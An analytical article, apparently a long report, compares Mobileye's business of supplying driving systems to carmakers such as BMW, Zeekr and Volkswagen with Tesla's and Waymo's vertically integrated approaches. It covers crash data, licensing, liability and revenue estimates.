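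Tesla says its Texas factory can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. Musk's pay package includes a target of 1 million robotaxis in operation, roughly 770 times the fleet that Robotaxi Tracker counted.

### Crashes and investigations

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. It covered the 3.1 million unsupervised miles driven up to October 18. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), nobody was injured, no airbag went off and no car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the result is unlikely to be luck, because a system only as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having no such crashes.

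The comparison is weak because Tesla collected the results and chose what to compare them with, and human crash rates vary a lot with the streets and hours. The distance is also much too short to draw conclusions about deaths, at only about a tenth of what human drivers cover per fatal accident.

Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* lists eight crashes involving Cybercabs in the two months after the launch. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometers per hour. The two that caused injuries happened during tests at higher speeds with a driver on board, so they do not contradict Tesla's report on its passenger service.

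The record of FSD in customers' cars is harder to defend. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, argued that crashes had risen faster than mileage for both FSD and the robotaxis. It counted 536 highway crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, up 160 percent on the year before, and 414 on other roads, up 186 percent. The number of FSD users grew by only 67 percent. This does not prove that the software got worse, because each user may now drive further with it and more of the driving takes place in cities. But it is a reason to distrust Tesla's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

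A separate legal question is whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, many of which regulators wrote for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, with answers due by October 30. A carmaker that bought a driverless system from Mobileye would also have to answer such questions about its vehicle, but Tesla has to answer for the software too.

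### Why other carmakers have not bought the software

Tesla has tried to become a supplier. Musk said in July 2023 that it was in early talks with a large carmaker about licensing FSD. In November 2025 he wrote that he had offered the software to other carmakers and they did not want it. He complained that those that did get in touch talked about small programs five years away, with requirements that made no sense for Tesla. Tesla mentioned no license to another carmaker in its results for the second quarter of 2026.

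Those requirements sound like normal business for a platform supplier, whose customers plan models years ahead and often try a new system in one model first. Mobileye has organized its whole company around supplying such customers, while Tesla has organized itself to operate without them.

Tesla's software would be hard to transfer to another company's cars. Tesla trained it on footage from its own cameras and wrote it for its own computers. Even Tesla's older cars needed a reduced version. Another carmaker would probably have to copy Tesla's cameras and computer and design its cars around them. It would then depend on a direct competitor for updates, and might have to send that competitor its customers' data. A Mobileye customer also depends on its supplier, but Mobileye does not sell cars.

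Tesla has its own reason to hesitate over licensing FSD. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk said many people were really buying FSD "with a car attached". If so, licensing it to other carmakers would remove one of the best reasons to buy a Tesla, and the fee would have to make up for the lost car sales. He may be happy to offer a license on terms few carmakers would accept.

Tesla has succeeded in supplying other carmakers with something simpler than driving software. In 2023 Ford and General Motors agreed to adopt its charging connector and use its charging network. The connector has a fixed shape and a short list of electrical requirements, so another company can design a car to fit it without knowing much about how Tesla works, but driving software has no such interface. Tesla's failure to license FSD is therefore decent evidence that tight integration between software and car, which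 helps a developer improve its system, also makes the system hard to sell, although a carmaker that falls far enough behind might still accept Tesla's terms.

### Mobileye's claim to be a direct competitor

In July 2026, shortly after announcing that he would step down, Shashua said that Mobileye now competes directly with Tesla. He argued that only these two companies have both self-driving technology and humanoid robots, and that this gives them a unique strategic advantage (Фрейман, 2026, *Основатель Mobileye заявил о прямой конкуренции с компанией Tesla*).

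The claim that the pair is unique is overstated. Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics and most of Motional, a robotaxi developer, and the robots Mobileye acquired with Mentee are not yet on sale. Mobileye's earlier description of Tesla as an indirect competitor still fits its main business better, because the two companies do not bid for the same orders.

Tesla affects Mobileye mostly through Mobileye's carmaker customers. When a driver chooses a Tesla for its software, one of those carmakers loses a sale, and Mobileye may lose the sale of an EyeQ chip. Losing sales to Tesla also gives carmakers a reason to want a system as good as Tesla's FSD quickly. Mobileye can benefit from that demand only if carmakers believe it will deliver such a system sooner than another supplier or their own engineers.

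## BMW and Zeekr: customers that turned to other systems

BMW and Zeekr, a Chinese electric car brand, turned to Mobileye for more than basic driver assistance, but both later chose other systems for their newest cars. BMW had signed up for a self-driving platform that did not arrive, while Zeekr got a working product and sold about 250,000 cars with it.

### BMW's shared platform

On July 1, 2016, BMW Group (2016) announced an alliance with Intel and Mobileye, then separate companies. The partners promised self-driving cars in series production by 2021, starting with a model called the iNEXT, which BMW also wanted to use for driverless ride-sharing in cities. They planned to develop an "open platform" for Level 3 to 5 automation and make it available to other carmakers. Preimesberger (2017) wrote in *Intel Now a Major Player in Driverless Cars with Mobileye Buy* that these carmakers could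 license and use the platform by 2021.

Mobileye had a large share of the work, contributing its sensing software, its maps and its driving policy, the software that decides what the car should do. Its EyeQ5 chip would interpret the camera images, and Intel's processors would combine the data from the different sensors. The partners planned to demonstrate a prototype and then test a fleet in 2017. They later set the fleet's size at about 40 cars.

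Fiat Chrysler joined in August 2017, the month Intel completed its purchase of Mobileye. Intel and its partners now described a platform that carmakers around the world could use while keeping their own brand identity. In principle this suited the supply model well, because two carmakers would share the cost of development and others could buy the result.

The partners missed the 2021 date by years. Chauffeur, Mobileye's Level 3 system, is still not on sale and is due to launch with Audi, one of BMW's main competitors. The research firm IHS had expected the sensor and camera systems that Intel and Mobileye wanted to develop together to earn around $10 billion a year by 2022, but Mobileye's entire revenue in 2025 was $1.9 billion.

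The delay alone is weak evidence against Mobileye, because most of the industry was too optimistic. Preimesberger noted in 2017 that analysts expected automated cars to carry passengers routinely within three to five years.

Fiat Chrysler is now part of Stellantis, which still buys Mobileye's simpler systems. But Shashua told analysts on Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that Stellantis had chosen other suppliers for another program with lower volume, a later start and more risk.

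### BMW's system with Qualcomm

In September 2025 BMW introduced the iX3, the first of a new generation of cars it calls the Neue Klasse. Its driver-assistance system, Snapdragon Ride Pilot, runs on chips from Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone processors. According to Qualcomm (2025), more than 1,400 specialists worked on the system for three years. The project therefore began in about 2022, a year after the old alliance's deadline.

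Qualcomm rates the system at up to Level 2+, an informal name for supervised systems that can follow a route on highways and in cities. The iX3 can drive hands-free on approved roads and can start a lane change when the driver glances at the mirror or nudges the steering wheel.

Changing suppliers gave BMW a bigger part in the development, but not the self-driving car it had promised for 2021. Qualcomm wrote the perception software, and BMW and Qualcomm developed the driving policy together, whereas the plan in 2016 had been for Mobileye to supply it.

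Qualcomm did not mention Mobileye in the announcement, and Mihiar Ayoubi, the BMW executive who spoke for the project, did not explain the change. The division of work is probably the best clue to BMW's motives. To change lanes after a glance from the driver, the car has to connect the camera that watches the driver to the driving policy, the software that decides when to move. A carmaker can design such features freely only if it can change that policy, and Mobileye keeps the core of its own closed.

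Ownership of intellectual property may have mattered too. Carmakers sometimes pay Mobileye for part of the engineering on a custom project, and Mobileye's *Form 10-Q* (2026) states that Mobileye alone owns any that results. That is reasonable for a supplier that wants to reuse the work for other customers, but less appealing to a carmaker with a large engineering team of its own. Price or delays could also explain BMW's decision, and Qualcomm's announcement does not rule them out.

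Qualcomm now offers Snapdragon Ride Pilot to every carmaker and Tier 1 supplier. Customers can buy it complete or add their own driving policy to Qualcomm's perception software. This is similar to the 2016 plan, because BMW has again helped a chip company develop a platform for other carmakers to buy. Competitors can benefit from the work of BMW's engineers, but BMW also stands to gain because Qualcomm improves the software with data from customers' cars.

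The breadth of Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride Pilot is probably a bigger threat to Mobileye than the loss of BMW's new models. Its simplest version uses a single camera for basic safety functions, so Qualcomm can also compete for Mobileye's simple EyeQ business. The system was ready for use in more than 60 countries at launch, with over 100 planned for 2026. A carmaker that sells worldwide therefore has an alternative to Mobileye in most of its markets.

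Shashua told analysts in July 2026 that some carmakers were experimenting with combinations of several suppliers' technology, typically in low-volume models where a failure would do limited damage. BMW does not fit that description, since Qualcomm (2026) announced six days later that BMW had chosen it as lead supplier of chips for driver assistance, automated driving and the digital cockpit in models that start next decade. BMW kept some freedom, because a lead supplier need not be the only one and Qualcomm described an agreement for chips, not perception software.

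### SuperVision in Zeekr's cars

Zeekr belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely and builds vehicles for Waymo. It was the first brand to sell cars with SuperVision, starting with the Zeekr 001 at the end of 2021. The cars had the cameras and chips from the beginning, but one of the most useful functions came much later.

In September 2023, almost two years after the launch, Zeekr released a software update for 110,000 owners. It let the car follow a route on highways, change lanes and take ramps while the driver watched. Mobileye (2023) said more than 1,000 test users had given it strong reviews and called the system a market leader, but at first it was available only in Shanghai and Hangzhou.

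The rollout then sped up. By August 2024 the highway function covered more than 150 Chinese cities, and Zeekr had delivered more than 240,000 cars with SuperVision, according to Mobileye (2024). That is about two thirds of all the SuperVision systems Mobileye had delivered by the end of 2025. Mobileye had shown that it could supply an advanced system in large numbers, but mostly to one brand.

Mobileye and Zeekr expected to do more together. In I-Connect007's *Geely Holding Group Expands Mobileye Collaboration*, Zeekr's chief executive, An Conghui, promised Mobileye's technology in more Zeekr models. Three more Geely brands, including Polestar, planned to use SuperVision. In August 2024, Mobileye and Zeekr announced new products for Zeekr and related brands, ranging from Level 2+ to Level 4 automation and using the EyeQ6 High chip.

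In the same announcement, the companies said they wanted to be "more responsive" to customers in China and planned to adapt Mobileye's technology to the country faster. Zeekr's engineers would be able to use Mobileye's tools to check data and deliver software updates more efficiently. Zeekr had presumably found the existing process too slow.

### Zeekr's own system

By then Zeekr had been preparing an alternative for almost two years. Nvidia unveiled Thor, a new car chip, in September 2022, and AutoFutures' *ZEEKR Chooses NVIDIA's new DRIVE Thor Platform for its Next Generation EVs* reported that Zeekr would use it in cars from early 2025. Zeekr chose Thor about a year before its customers received highway navigation from Mobileye.

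In January 2025, Zeekr (2025) presented a driving computer it had designed with Nvidia's Thor chip, which it described as the first from any carmaker. In March, Gabriella (2025) reported in *ECARX, Zeekr Group collaborate to advance intelligent driving solutions* that Zeekr had agreed to develop driving systems for Nvidia chips with ECARX, a technology company that Geely's founder helped start.

Zeekr calls its own driving system G-Pilot. By the spring of 2025 it included a function for city streets that Zeekr advertised as "map free". Zeekr also announced the 9X, a large SUV with two Thor chips, and planned deliveries for the second half of the year. It called the car "L3-ready", which means only that the equipment should be good enough for Level 3, not that the driver may look away.

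Geely was moving in the same direction. In 2025, the company began installing a driver-assistance system called G-ASD in its cars and expanded the computing center it uses for AI, according to Geely Automobile's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Zeekr did not criticize Mobileye in these announcements, so its reasons have to be inferred from the dates and wording. In January 2025 it argued that safe and comfortable automated driving needs both hardware and software engineering, which is an argument for doing both itself. Its early choice of Thor also suggests that it wanted to do both. Zeekr was planning a different computer before it could judge SuperVision with its main highway function, so slow updates probably strengthened a plan it already had.

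Maps may have been another reason. Mobileye's highway function reached Zeekr's customers a few cities at a time, and China's limits on exporting road data weaken one of Mobileye's best advantages, its worldwide map. A system that needs no detailed map can in principle reach a new city sooner, although it must rely more on its own sensors.

The August 2024 plans have not led to any announced Zeekr order for the new version of SuperVision. When Mahindra chose that version in April 2026, Mobileye (2026) counted the Indian carmaker as only the second customer for it, after the Volkswagen group.

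Mobileye still sells the older version in modest numbers. It expected to ship about 50,000 systems in 2025, up from an earlier forecast of 20,000, according to Statementdog's *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and slightly fewer than 60,000 in 2026. The 2026 forecast averages fewer than 5,000 a month across all customers, whereas Zeekr alone had averaged about 7,500 a month until July 2024. Part of the 2026 total is stock, since Mobileye delivered a little over 40,000 systems in the first half of the year while drivers bought only about 30,000 cars equipped with them.

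Each lost SuperVision sale costs Mobileye a lot of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, EyeQ chips brought in about 90 percent of the company's $508 million revenue, and SuperVision brought in more than half of the rest. That works out to at least $1,200 or so for each of about 20,000 SuperVision systems, the same revenue as 24 basic chips.

### Mobileye's place in China

Zeekr could also have turned to a Chinese supplier. Horizon Robotics sells driving chips together with software, much as Mobileye does. Huawei, the telecommunications company, supplies carmakers with complete driving systems, and Momenta sells driving software that can run on other companies' chips. These suppliers' engineers work near their Chinese customers rather than in Israel, and can test changes on local roads straight away.

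According to Mobileye, its revenue from products shipped to China fell from $640 million in 2023 to $424 million in 2024, and was $428 million in 2025. Revenue from the rest of the world rose slightly, from $1,439 million in 2023 to $1,466 million in 2025, so the whole decline in Mobileye's revenue over those two years came from China.

Some of the drop in 2024 came from customers using up chips they already had. Customers outside China did the same, and US revenue fell by 30 percent that year. US revenue then recovered almost completely, while Chinese revenue stayed at its lower level. The figures count revenue by where Mobileye shipped its products, so they include chips for Western carmakers' factories in China and for Chinese cars that end up abroad. Even after the fall, China was Mobileye's largest market in 2025, just ahead of the United States.

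The growth in this business now comes from exports of Chinese cars. Geely and Chery, two of Mobileye's larger Chinese customers, have sharply increased their sales abroad, and Nehushtan told analysts in July 2026 that the vast majority of those cars carry an EyeQ chip. Mobileye raised its 2026 forecast by almost a million chips, to just over 39 million, mainly because of these exports.

Chinese carmakers pay less per chip, however. In the second quarter of 2026, Mobileye shipped 3 percent more systems than a year earlier, but its revenue barely changed. Mobileye attributed its lower average chip price mainly to the Chinese exports. An extra million chips at less than $50 each brings in under $50 million, which is what about 40,000 SuperVision systems could bring in, so the exports are useful but a poor replacement for a large SuperVision customer.

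Nehushtan reasonably called the exports "a vote of confidence". Geely has its own driver-assistance system and several suppliers at home, yet it uses Mobileye abroad and has chosen it for future models. In October 2025, Mobileye told analysts that it had also gained Volvo as a customer that year. Geely's parent company owns most of Volvo's car business. Outside China, Mobileye has better maps and long experience with the safety ratings that carmakers need to sell cars in Europe.

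Chinese suppliers may eventually match that experience. Dan Levy, an analyst at Barclays, asked on the July call about press reports that one of Mobileye's very large customers was working more closely with competitors such as Horizon. Nehushtan answered that Chinese suppliers had not yet launched successfully in Europe, the United States, Japan or South Korea, though he allowed for exceptions in India and much smaller markets. India is an awkward exception because Mobileye names it as one of its main opportunities for growth.

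### What the two carmakers still buy

BMW and Zeekr both continue to buy important parts of their driving systems.

| Part | Zeekr 001 with SuperVision | BMW iX3 | Zeekr 9X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main driving chips | Mobileye | Qualcomm | Nvidia |
| Perception software | Mobileye | Qualcomm | Zeekr |
| Driving policy | Mobileye | Qualcomm and BMW | Zeekr |

BMW and Zeekr seem to have objected to buying chips, perception and driving policy as one package that they could not change much, rather than to Mobileye in particular or suppliers in general. BMW wanted a share in the driving policy, and spent three years developing a system with Qualcomm instead of buying another finished one. Zeekr chose to develop its own system, although Chinese suppliers offered complete ones, and took over nearly everything except the chips.

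Their choice of hardware fits this explanation. BMW says the iX3's driving computer has 20 times the computing power of the previous generation, and Zeekr put two of Nvidia's most powerful car chips in the 9X. Mobileye can tailor its chips to its own software, but a carmaker that writes its own software and expects it to grow has good reason to pay for spare computing power.

Mobileye's lateness could still explain much of BMW's move to Qualcomm, which might never have happened if the alliance had delivered a Level 3 car in 2021. Shashua expects more carmakers to choose complete systems once they see one supplier's technology working at scale. Zeekr's switch is hard to reconcile with that prediction, because Zeekr had seen SuperVision work in 240,000 of its own cars. He could reply that those cars used an older generation of chips and that highway driving in China was a limited test.

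The BMW and Zeekr cases do not amount to a general move away from Mobileye. Gasgoo reported that Mobileye expects to ship 7 percent more chips to its ten largest customers in 2026, even though those carmakers will probably build 5 percent fewer cars. Stellantis and Geely buy Mobileye's simpler systems for many cars and use other technology in some of their advanced ones.

BMW and Zeekr sell fairly expensive cars, and driving software helps them stand out. That makes them natural customers for Mobileye's SuperVision and Chauffeur, but it also gives them the money and motive to develop a system themselves. Mobileye may struggle to keep the carmakers most willing to pay for its advanced products, even as it grows in basic driver assistance.

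## Volkswagen: the main test of the supply model

While BMW and Zeekr turned to other systems, the Volkswagen group extended its use of Mobileye from basic driver assistance to robotaxis. Its Audi brand introduced the first automatic emergency braking to rely on a camera alone, and Volkswagen was the first to use Cloud-Enhanced ADAS, according to Mobileye. The group has also ordered Surround ADAS, SuperVision and Chauffeur for its private cars.

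The most ambitious project is the ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving version of Volkswagen's electric van. Volkswagen and Ford had earlier invested in their own developer, Argo AI, but closed it in 2022. By 2023 Volkswagen was testing vans with Mobileye's system in Munich and Austin. In March 2024 Volkswagen and Mobileye agreed to develop the van for large-scale production and for transport services in Europe and the United States, which Mobileye (2024) called a first for a global carmaker. They also planned to share modules between the van and the Volkswagen group's private cars to spread the cost across both.

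### Who does what

Volkswagen builds the van at its commercial vehicle plant in Hanover, where pre-series production began in March 2026. According to MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026), the self-driving vans pass through the same stages as every other ID. Buzz and then make an extra loop. There, workers fit a roof module with cameras, radar and lidar, install a powerful computer on the front passenger side, and calibrate the sensors.

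Mobileye supplies Drive, its self-driving system. MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary with its own shared-ride service in Hamburg, supplies the software that manages the fleet, helps passengers during the ride and connects to existing booking apps. According to Electric Cars Report (2025), MOIA also helps operators get started, with simulation, staff training and live monitoring of daily service. It sells the van, Drive, and its own software and services as one package.

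A local partner brings in the riders. In Berlin the partner is BVG, the city's public transport operator. In Los Angeles it is Uber, and in Orlando it is Beep, which runs self-driving shuttles. The first Berlin test vans appeared in the northwest of the city in October 2025, according to MOIA's *Here We Go! Autonomous Shuttles for Berlin* (2025).

MOIA combines a van, a driving system and fleet software into one package, so the arrangement is less modular for the buyer than for the companies behind it. MOIA's chief executive, Sascha Meyer, promises operators "everything from a single source", according to MOIA. A city transport department has little interest in combining products from three companies itself.

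### Who is responsible

A safety driver currently sits in each van in Hamburg and can take over. Once the vans run without safety drivers, German law divides the duties between the manufacturer and the keeper, the company that runs the vehicle. The manufacturer has to show the authorities that the vehicle can drive itself safely in its permitted area. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and provide a technical supervisor, who can switch off the driving system remotely or approve a maneuver it suggests.

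Volkswagen therefore has to vouch for driving software that Mobileye wrote. Carmakers already do this with simpler Mobileye systems, but those have a driver who can correct mistakes. After a crash, the vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate the victims even if it did nothing wrong, usually through its insurer. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. Victims may also sue the manufacturer and, under European product liability law, the maker of a defective component.

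Neither Volkswagen nor Mobileye has published how they would share such costs. Finding the cause of a crash could also be difficult. If a van stops in the middle of an intersection and another car hits it, the reason might be an error in Drive, a badly calibrated sensor from the Hanover plant or a remote supervisor who responded too slowly. A different company would be at fault in each case, and proving which one takes data from all three.

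The American rules are simpler for the ID. Buzz than for Tesla's Cybercab because the van keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Volkswagen therefore avoids many of the questions that the regulator put to Tesla.

### Who earns what

The companies have not disclosed Mobileye's initial fee for each Drive system or its share of the revenue per mile. On Mobileye's July 2026 earnings call, Shashua said he expected a robotaxi to take in about $125,000 a year, and that running the whole service would bring Mobileye five times as much revenue per car as supplying the system. Those figures suggest that Mobileye would receive roughly $25,000 per car per year as a supplier, if he spread the initial fee over the life of the vehicle.

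The remaining $100,000 must cover the van, charging, cleaning, insurance, remote staff and any commission to a ride-hailing company before Volkswagen, MOIA or the local partner makes a profit. Shashua based his figure on American ride-hailing, but a shared van in a German city may earn much less in fares because it competes with subsidized buses and trains. The city may, however, pay part of the cost.

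Volkswagen aims to have 100,000 of the vans on the road by 2033, according to Auto Trader. Even at a lower rate of $25,000 per van per year, that fleet would bring Mobileye $2.5 billion annually, more than its expected revenue in 2026. To reach 100,000, Volkswagen would have to build an average of about 14,000 vans a year from 2027, up from the roughly 500 it planned to build in 2026.

When an analyst asked in July whether the timetable for the 100,000 vans had changed, Shashua said it was difficult to give precise numbers. He thought the final total could be higher if the technology performed as he expected and costs stayed low. It could also be far lower, because the plan depends on cities and ride-hailing companies that have not yet ordered most of the vans.

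### Progress against the original dates

By April 2026 more than 100 vans with Drive were testing on public roads in Los Angeles, Austin, Orlando, Munich, Berlin and Hamburg, according to Mobileye. The vans and test sites have arrived more or less as planned, but the removal of the safety drivers is behind schedule.

| Step | Earlier plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First US city without safety drivers | First half of 2026 | Not achieved; Mobileye's July target was Orlando by the end of 2026 |
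| Commercial service with Uber in Los Angeles | Around the end of 2026 | 2027 |
| End of the Hamburg trial | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| Public operation in Norway | Testing in Oslo "soon", as of April 2026 | Approved, according to Mobileye's October results |
| Series production in Hanover | 2027 | Still 2027, as of September |

Public access has gone furthest in Hamburg, where MOIA began offering rides on July 15, 2026, to selected residents who had registered in advance and booked through its app. According to trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026), booking through the local transport association's app would follow. The rides were free, and every van carried a safety operator (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026).

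By December 3 more than 1,000 people could book a ride, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. MOIA had only ten vans in the trial, or more than 100 registered users per van, and the vans still had safety drivers. A MOIA spokesman said the tests were going to plan, although MOIA and its partners had just extended the project by eight months. The trial is a research project with an original budget of 52 million euros, half of it from the federal government. It provides useful practice in carrying passengers but little evidence about whether such a service can pay for itself.

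Mobileye reported an approval for public deployment in Norway in October, according to Gasgoo. This is progress, since six months earlier the vans had not yet started testing in Oslo. But permission to operate on public roads does not mean the vans are ready to operate without a driver.

The American dates matter most because Mobileye chose the United States for its first driverless operation. In October 2025 it was preparing for "the commercialization of driverless robotaxi beginning in 2026" (Mobileye, 2025). By July 2026 Shashua was aiming for a commercial launch in Orlando by the end of the year and had moved Los Angeles to 2027. He also mentioned driverless testing in early 2027 and commercial driverless service around the third quarter, but did not make clear which city he meant.

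A week earlier, Popa had reported that Volkswagen planned launches with both Uber and Beep in 2026. The dates may be compatible, because a service can start with safety drivers and remove them later. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, when the partnership was announced, Volkswagen and Uber planned to put the vans in several US markets over a decade, starting in Los Angeles. A delay of some months is small in a ten-year plan, but it is much more serious for Mobileye, which needs a working driverless service to convince other customers.

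In the autumn Mobileye reported closed-track testing in Orlando. Its vans were already driving on the city's public roads in April, so the track is probably for tests with nobody at the wheel. By early December 2026, no service based on Mobileye's system had publicly begun running without a human driver, and the company had less than four weeks left to meet its Orlando target.

Mobileye was also still changing the software. In July Shashua said a second generation was replacing the first, and a third, much more advanced one would follow in about a month. He told analysts that "the big problems are solved", but expected the system to reach its performance targets only by the end of the year. Even with RSS and redundant sensing to reduce the testing needed, introducing a new generation months before a driverless launch leaves little time to find rare faults.

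### MOIA's search for investors

Volkswagen may not want to pay for the rollout alone. In 2025 it decided to sell part of MOIA, and it held talks with Uber and Lyft, among others. *Is MOIA Being Shut Down?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the last two potential investors had withdrawn by September 2026 and that Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, had to admit it. Herger writes a blog on self-driving cars and has long criticized the program, so his predictions of MOIA's end deserve some caution. But the failed talks are a bad sign. Uber was willing to offer the vans to its customers in Los Angeles, but apparently not to buy a stake in MOIA.

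A robotaxi service needs money for vehicles, depots and staff years before it can expect a profit. If MOIA expands slowly, Mobileye earns fewer fees and less per-mile revenue, however well Drive works. A supplier has little control over how fast its customer expands and may know little about the customer's plans. When asked in July how Volkswagen's restructuring might affect the robotaxi program, Shashua said, "our information is not different from what you have".

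### The group's private cars

Volkswagen's orders for private cars are less exposed to MOIA's troubles. In March 2025 the group chose Mobileye and the Tier 1 supplier Valeo to provide Surround ADAS for future models on its MQB platform, used for many of its mass-market cars. Because these models sell in large numbers and do not have to operate without a driver, the order could bring Mobileye steadier income than the robotaxis.

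SuperVision will go into more expensive cars. Porsche leads the program, which also includes Audi models. Mobileye had planned the group's first launches with its advanced systems for 2026, but Shashua said in July that Porsche's production would start to increase in 2027 and would not reach a large volume that year. Chauffeur is also due in Audi cars in 2027. Shashua said both programs were on track, and neither Volkswagen nor Mobileye had announced a cancellation by early December.

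Mobileye offered some evidence of progress in April. A pre-production car with the new SuperVision drove more than 2,000 kilometers in the United States on an unplanned route, partly in severe weather. Mobileye said the system met its targets for the average time between failures and did better than competing systems. At an average of 60 kilometers per hour, the drive would have taken about 33 hours. Even with no failures, a drive of that length can only show with confidence that the system fails less than about once in 11 hours. That rate may be acceptable for a car with an attentive driver, but the drive is far too short to show whether the same technology is ready for Chauffeur or Drive.

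### Wayve, Nvidia and Volkswagen's other partners

In the fall of 2026 Volkswagen reportedly chose driving software from another company, the British startup Wayve, for future cars. Wayve trains a single neural network to drive from camera images, without detailed maps. About a dozen suppliers had demonstrated their systems in a city in southern Germany, and Volkswagen preferred Wayve to Nvidia on both technology and cost, according to WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026). Gernot Döllner, who runs Audi and leads the group's technology committee, reportedly favored Nvidia.

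Neither option was good news for Mobileye. The reported contest came down to two other companies, even though Volkswagen's engineers know Mobileye's technology well and Audi is about to launch Chauffeur. The choice also seems inconsistent with Shashua's explanation that carmakers try combinations of suppliers mainly in low-volume models. Volkswagen plans to have the roughly 1,200 people in the automated-driving division of Cariad, its software company, integrate Wayve's software with hardware that Cariad developed with Bosch, which is a large team for a minor project.

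Their jobs may help explain the decision. Nvidia would have developed the whole system, while Wayve's software leaves the integration to Cariad, which is already cutting 1,000 of its more than 4,000 jobs. A complete system from Mobileye would have the same drawback as Nvidia's for a carmaker that wants to keep its integration expertise. BMW made a similar choice when it developed its driving policy with Qualcomm.

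Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, went further and wrote that Volkswagen planned to drop Mobileye, which would force MOIA to change its technology. WinFuture's account does not support this. It describes a choice between Wayve and Nvidia for software that Cariad will integrate, and mentions neither MOIA nor the end of any Mobileye contract. Two months later MOIA was still expanding its Hamburg tests.

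Herger's concern about the longer term is more reasonable. Under the 2024 agreement, private cars and the van were to share modules. If later Audis and Volkswagens use Wayve's software while the van uses Mobileye's, the group will have to pay for two systems and save less by sharing parts. Carmakers keep a model for years, so the cars that launch with Mobileye's system in 2027 could sustain orders into the early 2030s, but it is unclear whether their successors will use it too.

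Even the van may not stay exclusive to Mobileye. In October 2026 Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division showed an ID. Buzz AD with Hyperion, Nvidia's standard set of computers and sensors. 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) that the vehicle is meant to support different self-driving systems. Potter explained in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can use Hyperion with Nvidia's driving software or their own. Mobileye designs its software for its own EyeQ chips, so the Hyperion version looks like a way to offer the van with a competitor's system.

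If it works, Volkswagen could replace the driving system without redesigning the vehicle, which comes close to the strict meaning of "open". Volkswagen would still have to test each combination and get it approved. Potter also noted that none of the projects at Nvidia's event was yet a full commercial service, and Mobileye's version is years ahead of this one in road testing.

Volkswagen reached this position partly through failure. It founded Cariad to write one set of software for the whole group, but now relies on many partners. Industriemagazin's *Kapitulation oder Geniestreich?* lists the American electric carmaker Rivian, Bosch and the Chinese companies XPeng and Horizon among them. These partnerships also change quickly. In June, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered a report that Volkswagen was ending its self-driving alliance with Bosch, although hardware from that work was still part of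 the Wayve plan in October.

Having several suppliers protects Volkswagen if one is late and helps it negotiate lower prices. It also makes Volkswagen a less reliable customer for all of them. Mobileye has won orders across the group's range, but it cannot assume that success with one model will lead to an order for the next.

### Holon and other customers for Drive

Mobileye's other main customer for Drive is Holon, a shuttle maker owned by the German automotive supplier Benteler. Holon designed its vehicle for public transport. In Hamburg it works with the city's transit company, Hochbahn, in the same research project as MOIA. Hochbahn has ten shuttles, also with safety drivers. It plans to let its own employees ride from January 2027 and selected members of the public after that, so it is at least six months behind MOIA.

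Mobileye has also described plans for Holon's shuttles with Lyft in the United States. On the October 2025 earnings call, it said this expansion and Volkswagen's both depended on removing the safety drivers in a first American city and getting type approval for both vehicles in Europe. A delay in Drive would therefore hold up both customers. Mobileye gave no separate timetable for Holon.

Hamburg offers an unusual chance to see how well one driving system transfers between vehicles. The van and the shuttle drive in the same city and can use the same maps and much of the same software. But they differ in size, sensor positions and how they brake and turn, so each needs its own tests. If Holon can catch up quickly once Drive works in the van, Mobileye will have good evidence that it can spread its development costs over several vehicles. The savings will be much smaller if the shuttle needs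 years of separate work.

### What divided responsibility makes easier and slower

The division of work lets each company start with work it already knows. Volkswagen can build and repair vans in large numbers, MOIA has run shared rides for years, and local operators already have riders. Mobileye can develop Drive without buying thousands of vehicles, and can sell the same system to Holon. A company that did everything itself would need more money and more kinds of expertise before it carried its first passenger.

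Most of these advantages appear only at scale. A normal production line saves little on a few hundred test vans, but the companies have to coordinate from the beginning. When Mobileye changes Drive, its partners may need to test the new version in the van and check that it still works with MOIA's fleet software and remote staff. Finding the cause of a fault in Hamburg may take engineers from three companies.

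Shashua acknowledged this drawback in July, when he told analysts that he expected testing and software updates to be faster outside a carmaker. He was explaining why Mobileye would also run its own robotaxis, so he had a reason to stress the problems with the existing arrangement. But his strong reason not to offend Volkswagen makes the remark more credible.

Still, the division of work probably did not cause most of the delay in removing safety drivers. The vans were on the road in six cities by April, and Shashua tied the Orlando launch to performance targets for the driving system, which Mobileye develops itself. If Mobileye had owned the vans and the booking app in 2026, it would still have had to meet those targets. The slower updates may have delayed it by some months. They will matter more once the vans carry passengers without a driver, because a serious fault could then keep the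 whole fleet off the road until every partner has approved the repair.

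## Waymo: a developer that runs its own ride service

Waymo can fix its driving software without waiting for a partner's approval, because it develops the software and owns every car that uses it. The company began as a Google project and opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It had about 4,500 cars that month, so each car made roughly 16 trips a day.

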